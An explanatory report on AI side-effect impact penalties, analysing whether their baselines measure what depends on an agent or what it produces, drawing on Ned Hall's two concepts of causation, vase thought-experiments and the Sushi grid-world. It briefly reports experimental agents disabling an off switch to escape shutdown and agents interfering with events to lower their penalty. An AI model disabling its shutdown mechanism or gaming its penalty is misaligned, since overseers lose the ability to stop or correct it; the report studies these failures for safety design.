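# Do AI impact penalties measure what depends on an agent or what it brings about?

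## What an impact penalty is and how it is built

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to discourage it from changing the world more than its task requires. Interest in such penalties grew out of AI safety research in the mid-2010s. The two best-known, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, date from 2018 and 2019. Both compare the present state of the world with a reference state and penalize the agent for the difference. Researchers usually defend this comparison by saying that the agent should be penalized only for what it caused. But an agent can cause an outcome in one sense of "cause" and not in another, so it matters which sense a given formula measures.

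### Agents, rewards and doing nothing

Most work on impact penalties is in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, each a full description of the world at one moment; a set of actions; a transition function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each next state when the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$; a reward function $r(s_t, a_t)$; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

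A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. Discounting multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29 now. The value of a state is the highest expected discounted total the agent can get from that state on.

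*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds one special action to this standard model, the noop, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for a single time step. The noop is easy to define in the small simulated grids where most experiments run. Outside them, it is less clear what counts as doing nothing, as Victoria Krakovna, the paper's first author, acknowledged in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. For example, a robot carrying a heavy box is not really being passive if it suddenly stops moving.

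### The side-effect problem

The heavy box example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which also set out the problem impact penalties are meant to solve. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking this vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every disruption in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising "change to the environment" in general. They expected side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of a room or a city may already reflect what people want.

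Some changes are part of the job, however. Krakovna and colleagues bring this out with a pair of examples. In the first, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase on the shortest path will break if the agent walks into it. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both agents would do something irreversible by default, but only the first could finish its task without doing so. A strict rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase and also forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. A penalty is more flexible, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. At each time step the agent receives

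$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the ordinary task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the reference state for the same moment. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two states, and $\beta$ sets how much that distance counts against the task reward.

Suppose, to take invented figures, that the short cut through the vase saves time worth 0.2 in reward, the omelette is worth 10, and $d$ is 0.5 for either breakage. With $\beta = 1$, breaking the vase yields 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the agent walks round it, while the omelette still yields 9.5. If $\beta$ is below 0.4, the agent breaks the vase; if it is above 20, the agent makes no omelette. Because $d$ is the same in both cases, the size of the task reward separates intended effects from side effects, and $d$ does not.

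Much therefore depends on $\beta$, and there is no principled way to set it. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever worked best in each test environment. Outside a simulation, the usual advice is to start with $\beta$ so high that the agent does nothing, then reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that lowering $\beta$ by a fixed amount can turn an idle agent straight into an unsafe one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs.

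### Baseline and deviation measure

Krakovna and colleagues split the penalty into two parts that a designer can choose separately. The reference state $s'$ is the baseline, and the function $d$ is the deviation measure. Lindner and colleagues adopt the same split and find that, together with the weight, it covers most of the proposals in the literature. Three baselines are in common use:

- The starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, is the state the world was in when the agent began.
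- The initial inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

The number in brackets is the moment when the imagined agent stops acting. The agent has been in the starting state, but it has to predict the two inaction baselines, which requires a model of how the world behaves when the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues supplied a perfect model in their experiments. Each baseline can also create an incentive for a different unwanted behaviour, which is why so much of the literature discusses which one to choose.

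As for the deviation measure, the obvious candidate is some direct distance between the two states, but the result then depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is either an unchanging object or a constantly changing one, depending on the description. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoid a direct distance by comparing what the agent could go on to do from each state. Krakovna and colleagues give the general form, which they call a value-difference measure:

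$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

The index $x$ runs over a list of "sources of value". Relative reachability uses states that the agent might want to reach, and attainable utility preservation uses alternative reward functions that it might have to serve. $V_x(s)$ measures how well the agent could do on $x$ starting from $s$. The weight $w_x$ is often one divided by the number of items on the list. The formula subtracts the current value from the baseline value, so a positive difference is a loss and a negative one is a gain.

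The summary function $f$ converts each difference into a penalty term. One common choice, $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$, penalizes only losses, while the other, $f(d) = |d|$, penalizes gains as well. Suppose a household robot has broken a vase and unlocked a storeroom, and that in the baseline state the vase is whole and the storeroom is locked. The sum below uses three sources of value and invented figures.

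| Source of value | Baseline | Now | Difference | Losses only | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers in the vase | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fetching a tool from the storeroom | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Returning to the charger | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average (each weight is 1/3) | | | | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Had the robot only unlocked the storeroom, it would have paid nothing under the first function and 0.1 under the second.

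The difference showed up in an experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone, as the formula would suggest, since an agent that escapes shutdown has gained options compared with the inaction world. But penalizing gains also discourages the agent from improving things.

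Either way, both inputs to $d$ are states. The penalty at a given step is therefore the same for any two sequences of events that end in the same state and share a baseline.

### What the baseline is for

Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), posted *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter asked whether an impact measure should also judge the baseline, since what happens by default is sometimes good and sometimes terrible. Krakovna replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what ought to happen. She wrote that its role is "to filter out effects that were not caused by the agent", so that the agent is not penalized for them and has no reason to prevent them. The commenter responded that letting someone die can feel like killing them. Krakovna answered that if nobody ever deploys the agent and someone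 dies in the meantime, the death is not the agent's responsibility and is not part of its impact.

Other work uses the baseline for the same purpose. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by Krakovna and several of the same co-authors, accepts that doing nothing can have bad outcomes but says the agent does not cause them, so they are not side effects of its actions. Amodei and colleagues had earlier hoped that comparing against a passive policy would isolate the changes "attributable to the agent's intervention". *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) rejects the starting-state baseline because it might penalise changes that the agent's action did not cause.

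These are causal claims, but the formula compares one state with another and has no term for causation. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna linked the comparison to causation by counting any difference from the world in which the agent does nothing as caused by the agent. Under this rule, whatever would have happened anyway does not count as caused by the agent.

Yet the paper on relative reachability also uses the word "cause" in a way that breaks the rule from the interview. In their conclusions, Krakovna and colleagues worry that an agent with the stepwise baseline is not penalized for *causing* side effects that would also occur after a noop. In their example, an agent is driving a car along a winding road, where a noop at any moment would lead to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. By the paper's wording the agent caused the spill, but by the rule it did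 not, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

Both uses are ordinary English, and philosophers call the two relations behind them dependence and production. An outcome depends on an act if it would not have happened without the act. An act produces an outcome if a connected chain of events runs from the act to the outcome. The agent in the car produces the spill, but the spill does not depend on what the agent did.

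Sorting the penalties by these two relations is this report's analysis of their published formulas, not the designers' own classification. Any sense of "cause" assigned to a penalty is an inference from what its formula penalizes.

No one else seems to have sorted the penalties this way either, though several authors have come near it. Naiff and Goel (2023) come closest in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field. They note that every baseline involves comparing an event with a world in which it does not happen, and they warn that centuries of philosophy on counterfactuals and causation should make anyone cautious about defining a baseline. They then distinguish "counterfactual" reasoning, about past events, from "causal" reasoning, about future events. The initial inaction baseline is counterfactual in this sense, and a baseline in which the agent stops acting from now on is causal. This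 distinction concerns when the event takes place, and both kinds of baseline test what would happen without the agent's action, which is dependence.

In the forum post *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, Alex Turner, who later led the work on attainable utility preservation, tried to isolate the effects for which an agent is responsible. His scheme penalizes an effect only if it needs the agent's action at some step and also shows up in the final outcome, so an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it receives no penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest using an explicit causal model in the design of a baseline, but for a narrower purpose. Their causal graph would identify the consequences of a finished task so that the agent does not undo them.

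The distinction is better established in the related literature on harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses cases of preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same result, to show that an event can harm someone who would have been no better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm against a default action, much as an impact penalty measures change against a noop. For preemption, it adds a second version of the measure that follows only some of the paths from action to outcome. In its example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them if Alice had not.

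## Dependence and production as two senses of causing

In the golf clubs case, Alice's theft produced Bob's loss, but the loss did not depend on the theft. The philosopher Ned Hall named these two relations "production" and "dependence" in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004). He argued that the word "cause" covers both, and that no single relation could have all the features people expect of causation.

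Hall's argument is about particular events, such as one throw or one breakage, not general claims like "smoking causes cancer". He also uses "cause" broadly. When lightning starts a forest fire, people usually mention only the lightning, but Hall counts the oxygen in the air and the dry wood as causes too.

### Five theses about causing

Dependence is the easier relation to define. Event $e$ depends on event $c$ if both occurred, the two are wholly distinct (neither is part of the other or logically tied to it), and $e$ would not have occurred had $c$ not occurred. To test this, Hall takes the state of the world at the moment of $c$, changes it just enough to remove $c$, and runs the altered state forward under the actual laws of nature. Everything before $c$ stays the same. An inaction baseline is computed in much the same way, by replacing the agent's action with a noop.

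Hall then sets out five theses, each of which sounds true:

- Transitivity: if $c$ causes $d$ and $d$ causes $e$, then $c$ causes $e$.
- Locality: a series of intermediate causes, unbroken in space and time, connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: whether a process is causal depends on what the process is like in itself and on the laws of nature, and not on its surroundings.
- Sufficiency of dependence: if $e$ depends on $c$, then $c$ is a cause of $e$.
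- Omissions: a failure to do something can be a cause, and it can be an effect.

### Suzy and Billy's rocks

The simplest theory of causation identifies it with dependence. Hall's counterexample is another case of preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, but Suzy throws a split second earlier and her rock gets there first. Her throw obviously caused the bottle to break. Yet the breakage does not depend on her throw, because Billy's rock, the backup, would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown.

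Defenders of the dependence theory have tried several repairs. One looks for a chain of dependence between cause and effect, and it works when the backup drops out early. Suppose Billy would have thrown only if Suzy had not, and he puts his rock down when he sees hers leave her hand. From then on, the breakage depends on Suzy's rock being in flight, and the flight depends on her throw. If causation is transitive, these two links make the throw a cause. In the original story, though, Billy's rock is on its way the whole time, so the breakage doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight, and no chain of dependence connects it to her throw.

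Another repair appeals to timing. Had Suzy not thrown, the bottle would have broken slightly later, and that is arguably a different event. Hall answers with a case from the philosopher Steve Yablo, in which Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors, a computer and an engine. If Suzy's rock strayed at all, the Smart Rock would break the bottle exactly when and how hers would have. Suzy's rock stays on course and breaks the bottle, so her throw is a cause even though it makes no difference to when or how the bottle breaks.

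Hall finds two other repairs more promising. One adds Locality, since an unbroken series of events connects Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, to the breakage. The other uses Intrinsicness. If Billy were absent, Suzy's rock would fly and hit in the same way, and the breakage would depend on her throw. Billy's presence doesn't change the flight itself, so her throw must also be a cause when he is there. A theory that starts from dependence therefore needs Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness to deal with preemption.

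### Double prevention

In Hall's next story, Suzy is piloting a bomber towards a target in a war, with Billy as her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot, and Suzy drops her bombs as planned without noticing anything. If Billy had not fired, the enemy pilot would have shot Suzy down. Hall calls this pattern double prevention, because Billy's shot prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. The bombing clearly depends on the shot, but it is less clear whether the shot caused the bombing. When Hall asked people informally, their answers varied a good deal.

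If dependence is enough for causation, the shot is a cause, but then Locality, Intrinsicness and Transitivity all fail.

Locality fails because the fight takes place hundreds of miles from the bomber and nothing passes between the two. Some philosophers try to fill the gap with absences, such as Enemy's not approaching and not firing. Hall replies that even if these absences have locations, they need not lie on Suzy's actual route, since she might have swerved had Enemy come.

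Hall adds some detail to bring out the conflict with Intrinsicness. Enemy was waiting for radio orders from his base, not looking for Suzy, and the orders would have told him to attack the nearest target. If the base had instead planned to order him home, and nothing else were different, the shot, the crash and the bombing run would be exactly as before, but Enemy would never have been a threat, and the bombing would not depend on the shot. Whether the shot was a cause would then depend on the intentions of officers who never sent an order.

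Transitivity would make Enemy's alarm clock a cause of the bombing. The alarm woke him that morning in time for his patrol. Without it, Billy would have had nobody to shoot, and without the shot there would have been no bombing. Yet the alarm only helped create a danger that Billy then removed.

Hall shows that causation by omission leads to the same three conflicts. The bombing depends on Enemy's absence from the sky around Suzy, for example, but no continuous series of events leads from that absence to the bombing.

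He keeps all five theses by dividing them between two relations. Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production, and the other two are true of dependence. Suzy's throw produces the breakage even though the breakage doesn't depend on it. Billy's shot is the opposite case, because the bombing depends on the shot but isn't produced by it. People rarely notice the difference between the two relations because most everyday outcomes also depend on the events that produce them.

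Dependence and production matter for different purposes. Suppose Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window and trips over a root. We would cite Suzy's throw to explain what led to the breakage, and Billy's tripping to explain why the window broke even though he was on his way.

Hall holds that dependence is the relation that matters to decisions. He imagines a poor player who cares only that the team wins. The team is certain to win if this player sits out and will probably lose otherwise, but the player could help to produce a win only by playing. The player should clearly sit out. Hall allows that production matters to a decision when the agent cares about production itself, like a person who wants to have played no part in an evil deed. This exception is relevant to impact penalties because a penalty is part of the agent's reward, and so part of what the designer makes the agent care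 about. In principle, a designer could base the penalty on either dependence or production.

### Hall's analysis of production

Hall was much more confident in the distinction between dependence and production than in any definition of production. The definition he offered covers only worlds with deterministic laws, where no cause acts backwards in time or across a gap in time. It doesn't cover the many reinforcement learning environments with probabilistic transitions.

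The analysis starts from sufficiency. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event $e$ if $e$ would still follow, under the laws, had those been the only events happening at that time. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Suppose that at every moment from some earlier time up to $e$ there is exactly one minimally sufficient set. Hall takes the members of each set to be the producers of $e$ at that moment, provided the sets fit together. If $S_0$ is the set for an earlier moment and $S_1$ the set for a later one, then tracing every member $x$ of $S_1$ back to the earlier moment must lead to exactly the events in $S_0$:

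$$S_0 = \bigcup_{x \in S_1} M_0(x)$$

Here $M_0(x)$ is the only minimally sufficient set for $x$ at the earlier moment. Without this check, the rule leaves out some events that are clearly producers and lets in some that are not.

Few situations are this tidy, because a backup adds another sufficient set. Hall therefore compares actual events with possible tidy histories. He calls $c$ a proximate cause of $e$ if both belong to a structure of events whose intrinsic features match those of some possible tidy history of an event just like $e$. He says $c$ produces $e$ if a chain of proximate causes leads from $c$ to $e$.

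While both rocks are in the air, there are two minimally sufficient sets for the breakage, one with Suzy's rock and one with Billy's, so the basic rule doesn't determine which throw produced it. Without Billy, the remaining events would form a tidy history that matches what actually happened from Suzy's throw onwards, so her throw is a producer. Without Suzy, the tidy history would include Billy's rock striking the bottle, which never actually happened, so his throw is not a producer. His shot at Enemy in the other story is not a producer either, because Suzy's bombing run was sufficient on its own.

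Omissions cannot be producers on this analysis, because the sets contain only things that happened. A noop therefore produces nothing if it is an omission, but it may be an event instead. Hall notes that if Suzy had not thrown, her arm would have stayed at her side, and he counts that as an event too.

Hall acknowledges that the match with a blueprint cannot be perfect, because Billy's rock has a tiny gravitational effect on the path of Suzy's, and he leaves open how close the match has to be. Whether something counts as a producer can also depend on the level of detail. Hall describes a component that fires only when it receives two signals, so both seem to produce its output. Inside the component, however, one of the signals only blocks something that would have blocked the output, so at that level of detail it is a double preventer.

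Some cases fit neither relation. Suppose Suzy has a second escort, who would have shot Enemy down if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still does not produce it, yet people are inclined to give Billy some credit. They are much less inclined to do so if the backup is instead an invulnerable shield around the bomber, and Hall left this puzzle unsolved.

Hall also didn't claim to have proved that there are exactly two concepts. He conceded that the conflict between two theses and three others doesn't show that each group describes a single relation, but he kept the grouping as a working hypothesis. He was unsure whether to speak of two concepts or two kinds of causation. He compared the question to motherhood, which can be based on genetics, pregnancy or upbringing, though it isn't obvious that "mother" has three meanings.

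### Rival views

Hall seems to have later abandoned the two-concept view. Beckers and Vennekens report this in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*. They point to Hall's *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007), in which he criticizes standard formal theories of causation for ignoring the difference between a system's default state and a deviation from it.

Some philosophers count only production as causation. Abrams, in *Productive Causation*, a draft paper, accepts that dependence and production are different relations but denies that dependence is a kind of causation. When a plant dies because nobody waters it, its death depends on the gardener's failure to water it and equally on the Queen of England's. For Abrams, neither omission caused the death, and the gardener is to blame because of a duty to water the plant. Hall had argued that dependence must be causal because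 explanation and decision rely on it. Abrams replies that this reliance is a fact about explanation and decision, not about causation. Abrams could also cite Hall's admission that people readily call Suzy's throw a cause but hesitate over Billy's shot. Andreas and Günther (2020) also treat production as more central to causation.

Henne, in *One Concept of Causation*, argues instead that experiments on how people judge causes point to a single, counterfactual concept. *Causal Pluralism in Philosophy* (2022) traces the apparent split in the psychological evidence to differences in experimental method, without choosing a side. Phil Corkum, in *Is 'Cause' Ambiguous?* (2022), raises a linguistic objection to the idea that "cause" has two meanings. If it did, as "bank" does, some sentences that use it once for both relations should sound like puns, and Corkum argues that they do not.

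In *Causal Reality*, Strevens tries to keep what is right in Hall's view without dividing causation itself. He proposes that there is one causal "stuff" and two levels of talk about it, one more abstract than the other. He had already argued in *Causality Reunified* that all claims about particular causes concern the same underlying network.

Beckers and Vennekens seek a single definition of causation that lies between dependence and production. They treat dependence as sufficient for causation and production as necessary, and unlike Hall they let omissions be links in a productive chain. On their definition, $c$ is a cause of $e$ if $c$ produces $e$ and the absence of $c$ would not also have produced $e$. The second condition handles cases like a railway switch. An engineer sends a train down the left-hand track, but the tracks rejoin, so the train would have arrived by the right-hand track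 anyway. Flipping the switch helps produce the arrival, but leaving it alone would have done so too, so the flip does not count as a cause. They also prove that $e$ depends on $c$ exactly when $c$ produces $e$ and the absence of $c$ would have produced the absence of $e$. A formal definition from 2026 also combines the two concepts.

We can sort impact penalties by dependence and production without accepting Hall's full thesis. The sorting requires only that one relation sometimes holds without the other, and Abrams agrees that this happens. If Abrams is right, a penalty that measures dependence still measures something that matters to decisions, but its designers should not describe it as measuring what the agent caused. If Henne is right, designers should not describe a penalty that measures production that way. Strevens's proposal seems to keep the same verdicts on particular cases and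 change only the account of what makes them true.

More would change if Beckers and Vennekens are right. In their broader sense of production, Billy's shot does produce the bombing, because Enemy's absence can be a link in the causal chain. Dependence would then always come with production, and the two would differ only in cases like the rocks, where there is production without dependence. On any view with a single concept of causing, designers who speak of effects "caused by the agent" would also not be using an ambiguous word, but their formulas would still penalize different things.

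Kistler (2024), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, gives some support to using the distinction as a tool in this way. He surveys existing accounts and finds that none fully reduces causation to something else, but that some help separate several useful concepts.

### Four vase cases

Four small cases involving a vase are enough to tell the two relations apart:

- Backup: a cat is already leaping at the vase when the agent knocks it over. Had the agent done nothing, the cat would have broken the vase in the same time step.
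- Removed barrier: a ball is rolling towards the vase, and a box stands in its way. The agent lifts the box clear without touching the ball, and the ball breaks the vase.
- Bystander: a visitor breaks the vase while the agent is vacuuming another room.
- Averted: the agent pushes the vase off a table and catches it before it lands.

The backup case has the same structure as the case of the two rocks, with the agent in Suzy's place. The removed-barrier case is an example of double prevention, with the agent in Billy's place. The table gives the verdicts. "Depends" means that the vase would not have broken if the agent had done nothing throughout.

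| Case | Does the breakage depend on the agent? | Does the agent produce the breakage? |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | No: the cat would have broken the vase | Yes: a connected chain runs from the agent's blow to the breakage |
| Removed barrier | Yes: the box would have stopped the ball | No: the chain runs from the ball to the vase, and the agent only removed an obstacle |
| Bystander | No: the visitor would have broken the vase | No: the chain starts with the visitor |
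| Averted | No: nothing broke | No: nothing broke |

These verdicts come from Hall's definitions, not from intuition, which may be a poor guide here. In *Why Your Causal Intuitions are Corrupt*, Clarke argues that no coherent theory can respect people's typical intuitions about both preemption and cases where an event creates a threat and also removes it.

The "no" for production in the removed-barrier case is the easiest to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), many standard examples of causing turn out to be double prevention. For example, someone who releases a catapult's catch only prevents the catch from preventing the launch. Yet it is hard to deny that someone who fires a rock through a window this way broke the window. Anyone who counts this as production should probably count removing the barrier too.

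The backup case requires the cat to be quick and already in the air. If the agent breaks the vase at step 5 and the cat would have reached it only at step 8, the vase is broken for three steps when it would otherwise have been whole. During those steps its being broken depends on the agent, and a penalty recalculated at every step could detect this. If the cat would have jumped only because the agent kept away, the case resembles the railway switch. Beckers and Vennekens would then not call the agent's blow a cause, unless the cat might have missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists them as dissenters from a nearly universal view that the blow is a cause in such cases.

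In the averted case, the verdicts apply only to the breakage. The push did produce the fall, which would not have happened without it. A penalty calculated while the vase is in the air may therefore count the fall, or the danger to the vase, even though nothing breaks.

### What the charges reveal

One can test a penalty on these cases by calculating its size in each. Suppose the value-difference formula has a weight of 1 and a single source of value, arranging flowers in the vase. The value is 0.9 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, and the summary function counts only losses. After the vase breaks, the penalty is 0.9 if the vase is whole in the baseline state and 0 if it is broken there too. Since the deviation measure stays the same, any difference in the penalty between cases comes from the baseline.

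A penalty that measured dependence would be 0.9 in the removed-barrier case and zero in the other three, while one that measured production would be 0.9 only in the backup case. If a formula imposed a penalty in both the removed-barrier and backup cases but not in the bystander case, either dependence or production would be enough to trigger it.

If the formula penalizes the agent in the bystander case, it is penalizing the broken vase regardless of who broke it, because the agent neither produced the breakage nor made a difference to it. The bystander case has to be checked before the backup case can support any conclusion, because a formula that penalizes every broken vase would also penalize the agent in the backup case, and there it would look just like a penalty on production.

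A formula could match one of the relations in all four cases and still differ from it in a fifth, so a match would not prove that the formula measures that relation in general. A mismatch is more conclusive. For example, a formula does not measure production if it assigns no penalty in the backup case even though its deviation measure registers broken vases.

### What is varied

A claim that an outcome depends on an agent is incomplete until one says which part of the agent's behavior to remove and what to replace it with. Some philosophers hold that causation itself is relative to such a replacement. On this contrastive view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, a full causal claim has the form "$c$ rather than $c^*$ caused $e$". For example, smoking a pack a day rather than not smoking may have caused Paul's lung cancer, but smoking one pack a day rather than two did not.

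In the bystander case, whether the vase's breaking depends on the agent's vacuuming varies with the action that replaces it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would still have broken. If it had gone to the other room and caught the vase, the vase would have survived. Impact penalties with an inaction baseline use doing nothing as the replacement, so they do not count the missed rescue.

How much of the agent's behavior we replace matters just as much. Suppose the agent lifts the box at step 1 and goes back to vacuuming, and the ball reaches the vase at step 4. If we replace only the action at step 4 with a noop, the vase still breaks, because the box is already gone. If we replace everything the agent has done since the start, the box stays in place and the vase survives. The breakage therefore depends on the agent's behavior as a whole, and on its action at step 1, but not on its action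 at step 4. The stepwise inaction baseline replaces only the last action, while the initial inaction baseline replaces all of them.

In the averted case, the two replacements also give different results, but the other way round. Without the catch, the vase would have broken, but without either the push or the catch, it would have stayed on the table. So the vase's survival depends on the agent's last action but not on the agent's behavior as a whole.

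Production does not vary in this way, since it concerns only the chain of events that actually happened. Beckers and Vennekens discuss a version of the bottle story in which both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough to break it. The breakage depends on there being at least one throw, but not on either throw individually. If a single agent threw both rocks, each throw would still have helped produce the breakage, but replacing only one of them would not have changed the outcome.

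## Comparing the world with its starting state

The starting-state baseline, $s'_t = s_0$, is the simplest of the three, because it stays fixed for the whole run.

The idea grew out of work on safe exploration, which tries to stop robots from wrecking themselves or getting stuck while they learn. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) used the example of a robot helicopter learning to fly. They allowed only policies that gave it at least a chosen probability of returning to its home state $s_0$ whenever the experimenters ended the flight. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to learn one policy for doing a task and another for undoing it. Before each action, the system estimated how well the undoing policy could get back to the start afterwards, and blocked the action if the estimate was too low. In a small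 grid world, a stricter threshold cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task.

Both methods forbid actions outright. Amodei and colleagues considered using the same comparison as a penalty, $d(s_i, s_0)$, but called it "very naive". They expected the agent to resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other agents.

### Change without attribution

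The formula $d(s_t; s_0)$ compares two actual states of the world, one present and one past. Testing for dependence would need a state from a world in which the agent acted differently, and testing for production would need the events that connect the agent to the outcome. The formula includes neither, so it measures how much the world has changed since the agent began, but not who caused the change.

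The four vase cases confirm this. As before, a whole vase has a value of 0.9, a broken one has a value of 0, and only losses are penalized. The penalty is 0.9 in the backup, removed-barrier and bystander cases, because the vase was whole at the start and is now broken. In the averted case, it is zero once the agent has caught the vase. In the bystander case, the breakage neither depends on the agent nor is brought about by it, so the formula measures neither relation. The penalty in the backup case is therefore no evidence that it measures production.

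The formula can also miss a difference the agent made. Suppose a visitor drops the vase and the agent catches it. The vase's survival depends on the agent, but it is whole now, as it was at the start, so the penalty is zero.

### Worlds that stand still

In some environments the starting-state baseline nevertheless gives the same verdicts as a test of dependence. Suppose the starting state would stay exactly as it is if the agent did nothing:

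$$p(s_0 \mid s_0, a^{\text{noop}}) = 1$$

In a world that only the agent changes, the state is still $s_0$ after any number of noops. The initial inaction baseline $s_t^{(0)}$ therefore equals $s_0$ at every step, and $d(s_t; s_0) = d(s_t; s_t^{(0)})$ for any deviation measure $d$. Comparing the current state with the starting state is then the same as comparing it with the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted.

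Krakovna and colleagues ran one experiment of this sort, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both led the agent to push the box where it could still be moved, instead of into a corner. The researchers note that the two baselines coincide in this experiment. That is due to the environment rather than the formula, and the baselines can differ if the room also contains something that moves on its own, such as a cat.

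### The Sushi experiment

Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world called Sushi to show what happens when something other than the agent changes the world. It represents a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action by the agent. A hungry human eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. One route leaves the dish alone, while another of the same length passes through the dish's square and takes the sushi off the belt. Taking the sushi is an example of interference, in which an agent stops a change it did not start in order to lower its penalty.

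The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the total reward that will follow each action in each state and corrects them by trial and error. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes. They explored at random at first, then less and less, and in the last 1,000 episodes they always took the action with the highest estimate. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 stands for the desired behavior and 0 for taking the sushi.

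An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. It had no reason to prefer either route and left the sushi alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both scored 0. With either inaction baseline, both scored close to 1, so the starting-state baseline caused the failure. The choice of discounting and summary function made little difference.

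Relative reachability penalizes the agent for states it can no longer reach. Once the human has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it, but taking the dish off the belt keeps some of those states reachable. Tuning the weight $\beta$ could not have solved the problem. Both routes earn 50 in the same number of steps, so any positive weight makes the agent prefer to take the dish off the belt.

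Krakovna and colleagues also tried a simpler deviation measure, unreachability:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s_0) = 1 - R(s_t; s_0)$$

Here $R(s_t; s_0)$ measures how easily the agent can return to the starting state, from 0 (impossible) to 1. The safe exploration methods checked something similar, but penalizing unreachability did not lead the agent to take the sushi. The agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, presumably because the belt never runs backwards, so the penalty is always 1, the maximum. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a forum post that summarizes the experiments, comments that unreachability avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

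### What a penalty charges for and what it encourages

Unreachability imposes the largest possible penalty in the restaurant but doesn't affect what happens to the sushi. The table shows why, using invented totals for a four-step route with a weight of 1 and no discounting.

| | Leave the sushi | Take the sushi | Gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Unreachability penalty | 4 | 4 | 0 |
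| Relative reachability penalty | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent that maximizes reward compares how much reward each option would bring. Any part of the penalty that is the same for every option, however large, cancels out of the comparison, so only the part that the agent's choice can alter affects its behavior. We therefore have to work out separately which effects a penalty counts and which behavior it encourages.

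A constant penalty can still affect an agent's behavior if the agent can change how often it incurs the penalty. A penalty of 1 at every step works as a penalty on movement, as noted in the forum post, and would favor a shorter route if there were one.

Because the agent compares its options, dependence affects its behavior even though the formula does not measure it. The next table shows the penalty in each vase case minus the penalty the agent would have received for doing nothing.

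| Case | Penalty for what the agent did | Penalty for doing nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Removed barrier | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Bystander | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Averted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences in penalty between actions exactly match what depends on the agent. In the backup case, for example, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase but has no incentive to spare it, since the cat would break it anyway. The difference is $d(s_t; s_0) - d(s_t^{(0)}; s_0)$. It includes the world without the agent's action because the agent is choosing between actions, not because the designer put that world into the penalty.

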